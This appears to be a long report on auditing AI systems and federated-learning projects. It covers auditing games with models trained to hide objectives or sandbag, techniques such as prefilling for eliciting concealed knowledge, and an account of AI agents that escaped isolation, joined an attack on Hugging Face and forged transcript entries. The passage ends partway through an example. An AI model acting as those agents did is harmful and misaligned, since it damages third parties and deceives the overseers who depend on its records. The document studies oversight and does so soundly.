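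People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to stick to its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

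A tool for reading the model's internals and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. In one run, an agent suspected from the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

### Better questions or a look inside?

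Queries have done better in later experiments. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using different techniques. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Reading the model's internals also helped, but less.

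Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
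|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model supplied a wide variety of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, mostly because the investigator used them too little or too cautiously. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

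Other tools for reading internals helped with some models. With chat alone, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. It found the bias in eight runs when it could see which concepts were active inside the model, but some query techniques found it in 15. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, tools that used internals lowered the average success rate by three to four percentage points.

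Reading a model's internals can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed in tests. They classified only one of five models correctly, and their probes of the internals wrongly flagged harmless models.

These results weaken the case for giving auditors weights in every audit, but they don't show that a public chat window is enough. The successful query techniques need controls that ordinary users may not have. Cywiński and colleagues note that letting a model write part of the user's message goes beyond standard access. An access agreement should list such controls, because a company can provide them with little effort and without revealing weights. Sheshadri and colleagues did not let their investigator search the training data or train the models further, so their experiment doesn't show how useful either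 would be.

All these researchers planted the faults themselves, usually with brief extra training, and such faults may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident. Even so, the success rate across tools was only 22 per cent for the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*. An auditor's failure to find a fault in a model of that kind is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### From one model to the whole company

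An audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The auditor may examine a safe public product while the company runs a riskier research model internally. The company may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. A model that is harmless in a chat may do damage when it controls other software over hundreds of steps. The public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

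To avoid such errors, auditors need to know which models exist, what the company's computers are doing and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which readers can use to judge how far to trust an audit's conclusion. Each level gives auditors all the access of the previous one and adds more.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence in the conclusion | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
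|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; talks with key staff | No glaring problems in one system; relies heavily on the company's word | Possible now, with early pilots completed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | Can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
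| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; all training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Can find most concealment, but not very sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware, inspections at short notice and several independently chosen teams | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

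They judge that AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and that only some very recent assessments had reached it. They add that these assessments would not count as audits under the standards of some other industries. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The dates for the upper two levels assume that significant investment begins soon, and they look optimistic. AAL-3 calls for cryptographic evidence of how a company trained its models, but researchers have so far tested methods like replay only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

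Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading AI company. The audit level should depend on how much harm a mistaken audit could do.

### What outsiders add and insiders know

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, who develop leading AI models, use outside assessors. It names three functions that assessors serve, which require different access.

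An assessor who reruns the company's tests to confirm the results needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. Rerunning a test often reveals errors in the original or shows that a small change in wording alters the score. An assessor who only reviews the method on paper may notice that a microbiology quiz doesn't measure the ability to build a weapon, but will miss a bug in the software that marks the quiz.

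Assessors can also test a model's robustness with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards, and may need little more than the ability to query the model. Finally, they can provide expertise the company lacks. This is particularly useful for classified subjects, where a developer may have neither the data nor the experts to write a good test.

The Forum insists that outsiders cannot replace internal teams, who have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. The Forum represents the companies under assessment and largely leaves them to decide when and how deeply outsiders get involved, but its point about knowledge is fair. Casper and colleagues similarly observe that further training can take weeks of trial and error to set up unless the developer shares its code and settings.

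### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies have good reason to be cautious about what they show auditors. An auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another. Anyone who obtained stolen weights could run the model without its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material.

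The oldest way to protect a company's secrets during an audit is to have the auditor work on its premises. The company can provide a secure room or a monitored computer, so that the weights and documents never leave the site. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since its more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. They also argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, because AI developers regularly recruit from each other.

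Remote access can work if the company runs the auditor's programs on the model and returns only the results. The auditor can first develop the programs on a mock model with mock data. But some results reveal more than they appear to, and an auditor with enough of them could reconstruct part of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

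Secure enclaves, the protected areas of a chip that can also certify training, prevent the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the auditor's questions, so the company can't prepare the model for them. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined's trial of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

One recommendation is to have a "clean team" read the confidential documents, as companies do in mergers. The team consists of a few people who take no part in decisions where the information would give someone an unfair advantage. Contracts and professional penalties can further deter leaks.

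After the audit, the company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, can receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one. Public readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. The auditor could help by stating whether the company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions.

All of these remedies have drawbacks. A supervised audit, for example, is slower than one in which the auditor has a copy of the files. But together they address most of the objections to deep access, so a company that refuses it altogether should have to explain why none of them would work.

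### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows the kind of access a company can grant voluntarily. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of software hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the exercises were scored.

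OpenAI invited two people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

| Subject | What the investigators got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack | The internal model behind the other 95 per cent or so |
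| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems to search for more |
| Staff | Detailed talks with nine researchers | A mandate to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Similar behaviour in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July |
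| Questions | Seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why | Whether this was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and how well the safeguards worked |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of the work | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact; it allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |

The investigators had access to records and staff but could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore reconstruct what the agents had done but could not change the exercise to see whether the model would do it again.

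The work doesn't fit neatly into the assurance levels. It took six days, less than the weeks that AAL-1 requires, but the transcripts and interviews went well beyond what an AAL-1 auditor would normally see. The case also supports the warning about auditing only public products. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal prototype that the company did not plan to release.

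More access improved the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and added a broader set of 1,196. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor who has to accept a company's selection of records can try the same check if there is a second set of records to compare it with.

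The agents had also tampered with the evidence. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, because some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. The investigators found only small and obvious tests of this trick, but they could not rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

They could not read everything they received, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. An auditor of records on this scale needs trustworthy tools and enough time as much as access.

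On 26 August, the investigators published a 91-page report and OpenAI published a 37-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. METR states at the start of its own report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

One reader in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company can redact it and decline to invite its authors next time. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

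The second criticism is the most serious, and METR partly concedes it. The investigators write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, so the pressure came from its need for access. An auditor with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

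## Who decides what counts as passing the audit?

In the 2022 framework, the project owner writes both the specification and the predicates, so an independent auditor with complete and truthful records can still pass a project whose owner left out something important.

Suppose fluent German speakers wrote 351 of the cities' 391 test texts, and people learning German wrote the other 40. The finished classifier sends 35 of the fluent speakers' texts (10 per cent) and 12 of the learners' texts (30 per cent) to the wrong office. The owner's predicates cover the learning rate, the number of rounds, the fusion algorithm and the hashes of the models. The owner has deleted the predicate about equal contributions, which a run with Krum could hardly pass. The cities and the aggregator followed the specification, so every remaining predicate returns "yes" and the FactSheet shows only passes.

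A predicate about overall accuracy might not help. The classifier sorts 344 of the 391 texts correctly, or 88 per cent, so it would pass if the owner required 80 per cent. It would still pass if it got all the learners' texts wrong, because it would then sort 316 correctly, or 81 per cent.

To catch the problem, the owner would need a predicate that compares groups, for example that no group's error rate may exceed another's by more than five percentage points. Checking it would require knowing which texts the learners wrote, and the cities may never have recorded that. With only 40 texts and 12 errors among them, the true error rate for learners could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. Somebody also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, such as five points rather than ten.

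### Conformity and adequacy

A project conforms if it followed its specification, and the specification is adequate if it was good enough for its purpose. An auditor can judge conformity by comparing the project's records with the specification. To judge adequacy, the auditor must compare the specification with something else, such as a law, a technical standard or an informed opinion about how many mistakes residents should have to tolerate.

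Specifying and checking are harder to keep apart when the specification is in ordinary language. An AI company's safety framework contains promises, such as to seek outside feedback on a model's capabilities, and someone has to decide what counts as keeping them. Homewood and colleagues describe three options. The reviewer can grade each promise as it stands, check specific controls that the company has derived from it, or rate how mature the company's processes are.

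One example of a control list is meant to keep a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is the company's documented argument that a model is safe enough. The controls include a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. A company could complete every review and hold every meeting but still have an inaccurate safety case because nobody raised the right problem.

In this approach, the company or a firm it hires chooses the controls before the review begins. Staff can follow specific controls more easily than vague promises, which may improve compliance. But the company also decides what keeping its own promise involves. If the reviewer instead judges directly whether the company kept the promise, the company loses that power, but two reviewers may well reach different verdicts.

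### Four possible authors

Audit criteria can come from the owner, the auditor, a standards body or the law. Each choice gives somebody influence over who passes.

| Who writes the criteria | Who gains influence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Project owner | The people whose work is under audit | They set easy tests or leave out awkward ones, perhaps without meaning to |
| Auditor | The audit firm, and clients who can choose between firms | Clients choose the firm with the easiest criteria, and nobody can compare results from different firms |
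| Standards body | Organisations that can afford to send experts to committees | Companies shape the standard in their own interest, or it is out of date when it appears |
| Law | Legislators and the people who lobby them | Precise rules don't fit new systems, and vague ones are easy to satisfy |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and pass marks, because an auditor who can only confirm the company's chosen tests may never examine the most serious risk. They also suggest that auditors register their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so nobody can adjust them afterwards.

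This freedom also makes it easier for companies to look for a lenient auditor, which Lam and colleagues call "opinion shopping", a term from accounting. A common standard would make opinion shopping harder, but Brundage and colleagues warn that standards traditionally take years to update while AI changes within months. They would keep the goals fixed and let the methods change, and have a body oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their credentials.

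Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing the most capable AI systems that were detailed enough to use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build. A committee can't solve that problem by agreeing on a passing score.

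New York City's law on automated hiring tools sets a precise requirement that has little force. Employers must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 20/40, or 0.5. The cities' predicates lacked this kind of comparison. But as Lam and colleagues point out, the tool doesn't have to pass. The employer complies, however bad the ratio, if the audit took place within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

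### Assurance audits

Lam and colleagues designed the criterion audit for laws of this kind. In a criterion audit, an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. It is a form of assurance audit, which is meant to give outsiders a reason to trust a conclusion they can't check themselves, as a financial audit does for a company's accounts. The auditor first turns the requirements into conditions that the available evidence can clearly confirm or refute, and the system must meet all of them. The criteria and at least part of the results must be public, and the auditor must have standardised training and accreditation.

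The auditor can gather evidence by direct assessment or by indirect verification. In a direct assessment of the cities' classifier, the auditor would run it on the test texts and count the errors in each group. In an indirect verification, the cities would count the errors and submit the results. The auditor would then check how they had grouped the texts, review the records and perhaps watch someone repeat the calculation. Either method would reveal the learners' 30 per cent error rate, but only if a criterion required separate counts for each group.

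Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for the New York law. Eight concern the statistics, including how the company defines a successful outcome, since a tool may look fair when judged by interviews but unfair when judged by job offers. The other six, which go beyond what the law explicitly requires, cover whether someone at the company is accountable for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks properly. Lam and colleagues consider the statistics unreliable without this context. For instance, if a hiring tool lists candidates over several pages, recruiters may mostly contact those on the first page, and an analysis that ignores the order of the list could miss the bias.

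With the extra criteria, what is formally a conformity audit also addresses part of the adequacy question. But when auditors write the criteria, an employer who finds them burdensome can hire a firm that checks only the ratios. All the authors work for BABL AI, which sells these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the method but also have direct experience of this market.

Lam and colleagues cite an international assurance standard under which good criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The cities' predicates are reliable and easy to understand, but incomplete. An auditor applying such a standard could object to the predicates before training began, instead of passing the project and leaving the residents to discover the problem.

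### What Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York already had similar safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later.

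The requirement applies to a company that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, count towards the total. A company that first meets these conditions after the start date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

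From 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, but its framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles models it uses only internally.

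The auditor then checks whether the company complied with the section of the act that contains these duties. Under that section, the company must, among other things, follow its own framework, review it every year, publish reports on new models and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Levi and colleagues say the audit covers the company's obligations under the act in general, but the audit clause refers only to this section. The rules on reporting serious incidents within 72 hours and on protecting whistleblowers are in other sections.

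| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Auditor | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Method | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Access | All materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published |
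| Restrictions | The company may require the auditor to work on its premises, keep the contents confidential, and limit note-taking, copying and removing material |
| Report | Whether the company substantially complied; any material deviations, with the reasons and recommendations; a detailed assessment of internal controls; the people involved, conflicts of interest, methods and types of evidence; the lead auditor's signature |
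| Publication | Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Storage | The company keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for skipping the audit or breaking one's own framework |

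Unlike New York City's law, the act therefore punishes the failure itself as well as a missing audit. However, a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. If one company promises to delay any model that fails a security test and another promises to "consider" the results, only the first risks a fine for releasing a failed model on time. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue, so fear of fines may not affect the framework's wording much. Concern for its reputation could lead a company to make either stronger or weaker promises.

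In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a technology trade association, called the bill's audit requirement impossible to meet because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of such models. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the audit is relatively modest, since it checks whether a company follows its published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The centre also expects the wait until 2028 to give auditors time to prepare.

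NetChoice is right about the lack of standards, but this matters less when the company's framework supplies the criteria. A column in The Korea Times (2026) notes that large accounting firms already know how to audit an organisation against a stated set of controls, and that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. A weak auditor can therefore stay in business, and the act lets that auditor decide what "substantially complied" means.

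The rules give auditors broad access to documents but no explicit right to interview staff or test a model. An auditor could argue that it needs both to assess internal controls, and a company could disagree. The limits on note-taking may also make it hard to keep the records that Brundage and colleagues recommend, which would let another auditor repeat the work.

The act gives state officials access to the report with redactions for trade secrets, security and other protected matters, so they too may not see all of it. However, a separate clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

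### California's attempt to have others set the standards

California's SB 813 began as a plan to stop both companies and auditors from setting the audit criteria. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses a version that would have created a seven-member state commission to write two kinds of standards. A minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, and an advanced standard would also have covered adequacy, including whether a company's measures against foreseeable risks were good enough.

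The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It contrasted the commission with established standards organisations, in which thousands of experts may work for years to reach agreement. The point about expertise is reasonable, but a standard that took years to agree on would probably arrive late.

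The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such commission. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, measures and methods it would use, and the agency decides whether the applicant is qualified. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies help identify suitable standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

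So the auditors will write many of the criteria, and the state will vet the auditors. This is more flexible than a fixed standard. The agency must set out procedures for suspending an organisation that performs badly, and each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which should help them notice if one is much easier to satisfy than the others. But a company can choose the organisation whose methods it prefers, or choose none, because participation is voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit will be relevant evidence but won't settle the case.

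Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations and called California's two laws a small step towards a uniform standard. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed organisation twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The organisation would check their compliance and assess whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate, with access to staff and records.

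### Would publishing the criteria be enough?

One could reply that a weak specification will not last once it is published. If the cities published their predicates before training, an immigrant aid group might notice that none of the predicates concerned language and complain to the councils. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

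An investor who dislikes what a company discloses can refuse to buy its shares, but people affected by a model may not have a similar choice. Someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, and a resident can't send a complaint about a street lamp to a different city. Their criticism has an effect only if a council, court or regulator is willing to act on it.

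Readers also find a bad rule more easily than a missing one. A FactSheet with twenty sensible predicates looks thorough, and a critic has to think of any predicate it leaves out. The people with the most reason to notice an omission may have trouble doing so, since someone still learning German is unlikely to read a technical specification in German.

Publishing a test can make it less useful, because a company may improve its score on the published measure and little else (Goodhart's law). Lam and colleagues acknowledge that companies could work backwards from their published criteria to game an audit, though they don't expect this to be an immediate problem. Brundage and colleagues would keep the test questions private and have companies promise not to train on them. The cities could likewise publish the rule that error rates may differ by at most five points, but keep the test texts secret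 from whoever trains the model.

Published criteria are much more likely to improve if a competent person has the job of criticising them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports, including any disagreement with a report's main claims. Such a review can assess adequacy without an agreed pass mark. The cities could do something similar at little expense by having their auditor publish, before training starts, a list of the predicates it would add. The owner could still refuse to add them, but the councils would know what a passed audit had not checked.

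## How does the separation work in a consortium?

A company that trains a model alone can inspect its own data and computers, but the members of a consortium, who may be competitors, can't inspect each other's. For example, the drug companies AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda each keep thousands of protein structures secret. Apheris, the Berlin company that runs their shared platform, says the five jointly adapted OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, in under ten weeks without sharing these structures.

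The companies had good reason to cooperate. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Apheris's chief executive points out that only about 2 per cent of the structures in the public training databases come with a druglike molecule. But a company could hold back its most valuable structures and still receive a model trained on everyone else's. Each would also like the model to work best on its own kind of molecule. The members therefore need a specification that binds all of them and an auditor they all trust.

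### What kind of organisation is in charge?

Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, asked what kind of organisation should run a federation. They held a workshop at a power systems conference in Budapest in September 2024 and interviewed specialists, consulting 15 experts from health, finance and energy in all. From these discussions they derived three questions:

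1. Do the data holders compete or collaborate?
2. Does a central server run the training, or do the members exchange updates directly?
3. Does one organisation own the model, or do the members share it?

Barbereau and colleagues then applied the questions to four projects already in use. Google's phone keyboard was an in-house project, with competing data holders, a central server and a single owner. The other three were health consortia, whose members collaborated and shared ownership. Two were decentralised and one had a central server, so the answer to the second question did little to predict the form. They also expect joint ventures that sell their models, and federations run by a third party such as a financial regulator. Four projects and 15 experts provide little evidence for a general theory, and Barbereau and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise.

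Their three questions leave out who checks the work. They focus on the orchestrator, which runs the server and makes many decisions that belong to a project owner. They observe that whoever starts a collaboration usually controls it, and that members with more data or a larger market share can use that advantage to get their way.

### A lead member, a committee or a provider

In many medical studies, one hospital acts as the project owner. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes the usual arrangement, in which the site responsible for the statistics both defines the model and combines the updates. That site can write a specification that favours itself, though the other members can read the specification. It can also depart from the specification when it combines the updates, and the other members would notice this only by comparing logs.

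A project's lead can unintentionally specify a model that suits its own data better than other members' data. In the Cancer AI Alliance, four American cancer centres train models together. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes a project to predict which patients need early radiation to protect their bones. Its researcher plans to try out models on Fred Hutch's own patients, choose one structure and send it to the other centres. That structure may suit Fred Hutch's patients better than anyone else's. The other centres each keep about 30 per cent of their data for testing, so they could notice if the model performed poorly on their patients, but they could not tell from that result whether the structure was the cause.

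Fred Hutch also coordinates the alliance, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. But Fred Hutch's influence has limits. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* reports that each centre has two of the eight pilot projects and that MSK has representatives on the steering committee. A centre that favours itself in one project may have to accept an unfavourable specification in the next.

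Competitors can also let one company lead. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes how the drug company Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models and, in return, trains those models on their data. Lilly has an interest in models that suit its own research, and a company that is unhappy with them can leave.

If a committee of all members writes the specification, a majority can favor itself at the expense of the rest. The outvoted members will notice at once, because they took part in the discussion, but they need someone outside the majority to hear their complaint. An omission that suits every member is harder to catch, since only an outsider would object. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* describes a European pilot study in which all the data holders jointly controlled the consortium and decided the purpose and means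 of the work. Some software gives each member a veto. In Fed-BioMed, a medical platform that *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) discusses, each data holder must approve a training job before it runs.

An outside provider has no data of its own to favour, but it might choose settings that please its largest customer, reduce its own costs or make it hard for members to switch providers. The members may lack the expertise to notice, which is often why they hired a provider. They can protect themselves by dividing up the owner's powers. For example, Apheris' *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025) explains that the OpenFold3 model came from a laboratory at Columbia University. Apheris says that data holders on its network decide which computations may run on their data, and that the members own the resulting models. It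 also reports attack tests for leaks of sensitive data, but such tests can't show whether every company trained as agreed.

STRONG-AYA, a network for research on cancer in teenagers and young adults, has a separate contract with its technology provider. *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems* says the network requires researchers to set out their analyses in advance and publish the code, so people outside the network can also look for problems.

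### The German cities as an organisation

The cities' text classifier was closest to the provider model. The 2021 version used 3,903 ideas from one real city, split into 3,512 training texts and 391 test texts. Each of the three imaginary cities received about 1,170 of the training texts. The ideas fell into eight categories, in the same proportions in both sets.

In the example, the three cities agreed that an independent aggregator would supply the technology and manage the training, and they agreed on the texts for testing each new version of the model. Real cities would also have to agree on the rest of the specification and on the categories. If one city filed a broken street lamp under road safety and another filed it under public lighting, a shared classifier would learn contradictory rules.

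Actual cities told the researchers they were willing to experiment but wanted a service provider to handle the set-up. Lack of expertise is the likely reason, since each city needs people who can prepare the texts and train a model. A city without such people will probably also leave choices such as the fusion algorithm to the provider.

Because the researchers divided the texts at random, the simulated cities were nearly identical. If a tenth of the 3,512 training texts were about cycling, each city would have a more than 95 per cent chance of receiving between 100 and 134 of them. Real cities differ far more, and those differences cause many of the arguments about whose data should count.

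The imaginary cities also had no lawyers, budgets or rivalries, and none could threaten to leave. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* reports on three years of building a real network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. The network's members found that success depended far more on governance, trust and understanding between professions than on sophisticated algorithms. Yet *Real-world federated learning in radiology* reports that most research on federated learning still uses simulations. Even if a simulation shows that the software records every step, it can't show whether a real city would accept an auditor's verdict against it.

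### A working consortium for blood tests

BloodCounts! is an international consortium that studies routine blood tests. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) installed its platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, and describe it in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*.

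| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Specifying | The study protocol and agreements set who may take part, in which role and until when; the research team chooses the model and training settings |
| Aggregating | A central server |
| Checking | A program on the server checks permissions before every round and signs a record of each decision |

The program checks whether the study's approval is still valid, whether the institution is still a member and whether its role allows it to train. If any check fails or returns no answer, the program excludes the institution from that round. It made the right decision in all 47 test cases, which included attempts to get around the rules.

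These checks prevent a hospital from training after its ethics approval expires, but a hospital with valid approval could still send a false update, which Zhang and colleagues say requires other defences. The program also runs on the same server as the aggregation, so the hospitals would be safer with their own copies of its records. The consortium has automated part of the auditor's work, but its papers name no separate organisation as auditor.

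Two members have used the platform for real training. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on data from a hospital in Amsterdam and from NHS Blood and Transplant, the British blood service. In the training data, 2.8 per cent of the Amsterdam samples, which came from hospital patients, showed iron deficiency, compared with 19.5 per cent of the British samples, which came from blood donors.

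The team compared several ways of combining the two sites' work. The scores below are the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sample with iron deficiency above a randomly chosen sample without it.

| Training method | Amsterdam | British blood service |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| Average weighted by number of samples | 0.938 | 0.843 |
| FedMAP, which adapts the model to each site | 0.959 | 0.867 |

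Weighting by sample size is the standard method, but here it produced a lower score at both sites than each got by training alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra weight given to Amsterdam, which had about 1.4 times as many training samples. But that ratio gives weights of roughly 58 and 42 per cent, and they did not try equal weights, so the drop may have come mostly from differences between the two populations. When measured by balanced accuracy instead, the British site gained from the weighted average while Amsterdam lost. A member with more weight therefore doesn't necessarily get a better model, and two members who use different measures can disagree about who lost out.

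### A dispute among five members

Suppose five cities, A to E, have 700 texts each and combine their replies by a weighted average instead of Krum. City A leads the project, and its specification weights A's replies at 40 per cent and each other city's at 15 per cent. Equal weights would be 20 per cent each. A says its staff label texts more carefully, which may be true.

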